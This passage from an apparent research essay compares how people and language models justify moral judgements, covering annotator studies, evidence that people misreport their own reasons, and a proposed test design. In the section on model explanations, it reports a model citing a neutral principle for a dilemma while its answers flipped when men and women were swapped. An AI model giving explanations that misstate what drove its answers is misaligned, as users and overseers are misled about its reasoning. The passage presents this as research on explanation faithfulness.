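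With only five annotators, it is also hard to distinguish how people in general give reasons from the habits of these five. If two of them tended to tick "promises" whenever someone had agreed to do something, that alone could produce much of the difference over promises. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that the pool is culturally narrow. Repeating the study with fifty annotators would show how much the overlap among people, and between people and models, depends on who the annotators are.

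Russo and colleagues used reasons from many more people and also found that models' reasons were less varied, although nine of the ten most common values were the same for both. But the human reasons for each dilemma came from many commenters, and one person asked repeatedly would probably give the same few values too. So this is better evidence that a model can't represent a crowd than that it reasons differently from a person.

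### Do people know their own reasons?

Comparing the reasons people and models give shows what their judgements depend on only if those reasons produced the judgements. There is good evidence that people's stated reasons often don't produce their judgements. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put versions of the runaway-train dilemmas to about 5,000 website visitors, mostly from English-speaking countries. Among those who saw the given dilemma first, 89 percent thought it permissible to turn the train towards one person to save five, and 11 percent thought it permissible to push a man in front of it.

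The researchers then asked people who had judged the two cases differently to explain why. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it based the judgement on any factual difference between the cases. This is a very low standard, but 70 percent of the 330 explanations they analysed failed to meet it. Some people cited a gut feeling. Others appealed to the number of lives saved in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other, without saying why the two cases called for different principles.

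The 70 percent figure may be too high. Hauser and colleagues set aside another 267 answers that were blank or added an assumption, such as that a man's body couldn't stop a train. Someone who really believed that would have had a good reason to judge the cases differently. If all 267 counted as sufficient, the share of insufficient explanations would fall to 39 percent. The true figure is presumably in between, because some answers were blank and some of the assumptions may have been afterthoughts.

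Two other dilemmas differed only in whether one person's death was a means of saving the five or a side effect. Both involved throwing a switch, so pushing couldn't explain any difference in judgement. When the death was a means, 56 percent of people judged acting permissible, compared with 72 percent when it was a side effect. Very few people judged the two cases differently in one session, so the researchers wrote to some who had seen only one case and asked about the other, on average 20 weeks later. They got 23 usable explanations from people whose answers differed, and 20 of these were insufficient. Some of the 23 may have changed their minds over those months, in which case they had no principle to report. But that can't explain the 16-point difference between the original groups, who were seeing the cases for the first time.

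People are better at reporting some influences on their moral judgements than others. In *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) examined three principles: that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it, and that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. Participants generally mentioned the first two when they explained their judgements, but not the third.

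None of the ten principles in Machidon and colleagues' study distinguishes harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect. If that distinction affected the annotators' judgements, they could not have recorded it by ticking principles. People and a model could both tick "harm" for the same act even if only the people would judge the act differently had the harm been a side effect.

### Do models' reasons predict their answers?

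A model's explanation is more text that the model has generated, and it may or may not reflect what determined the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations at least help to predict what a model will do next. They gave another model a question and the first model's answer, and had it predict the first model's answer to a similar question. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

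(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 73 percent, the score is 0.03/0.30, or 10 percent. Across 18 models and seven kinds of question, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so the explanations contained information. But the average for Moral Machine dilemmas was only 6 percent, the lowest of the seven.

One of these dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2's answer was to stay on course, and the stated reason was a principle against taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve. The stated principle favours staying on course both times, whereas a preference for saving women fits both answers. Because a model's answers can vary between runs,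 repeated runs would be needed to rule out chance here.

Machidon and colleagues found that models and annotators justify similar verdicts somewhat differently, but they say explicitly that this comparison is not evidence of what caused the models' judgements. Models and annotators might rely on the same facts despite justifying their verdicts differently, and a model that learned to give the same justifications as people might still rely on different facts.

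### Separating two reasons for the same answer

The considerations test is a better way to find out what verdicts depend on, because it changes the facts of a case and doesn't rely on stated reasons. The stolen-car item can't separate a concern with relevance from a concern with wrongdoing, because either is enough to reject the excuse. Three invented variants would help to separate them:

| | The excuse admits no wrongdoing | The excuse admits wrongdoing |
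|---|---|---|
| It bears on the toll | "I have a pass that covers it" | "I stole a pass that covers it" |
| It doesn't bear on the toll | "I borrowed this car" | "I stole this car" |

Someone who cares only about relevance will accept both excuses in the top row and reject both in the bottom row, while someone who cares only about wrongdoing will accept the left column and reject the right. They will agree about the ordinary pass and the stolen car, and disagree about the borrowed car and the stolen pass. Most people probably care about both, so it would be useful to measure how much relevance and wrongdoing each affect the share of people, and of a model's repeated runs, that reject the excuse.

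Using all four versions also shows whether the two factors interact. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for changing only one feature at a time, since a feature may matter only in combination with another. For example, an admission of theft might make people much less willing to accept a relevant excuse, but they would reject an irrelevant one anyway.

In Sauter and Schirmer's experiment, how strictly a model judged the original dilemmas did not predict how far its judgements shifted when the context changed.

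Each participant should see only one version, because Hauser and colleagues found that people tend to give the same answer to nearly identical cases when they see them together. To measure the shift between two versions to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 770 people for each version, or roughly 3,100 for the four toll-booth excuses. To measure the average shift across 50 different items changed in the same ways, they would need only about 16 people per version of each item. That would show whether relevance generally matters as much to a model as to the people in the sample, but not whether it does in any one case.
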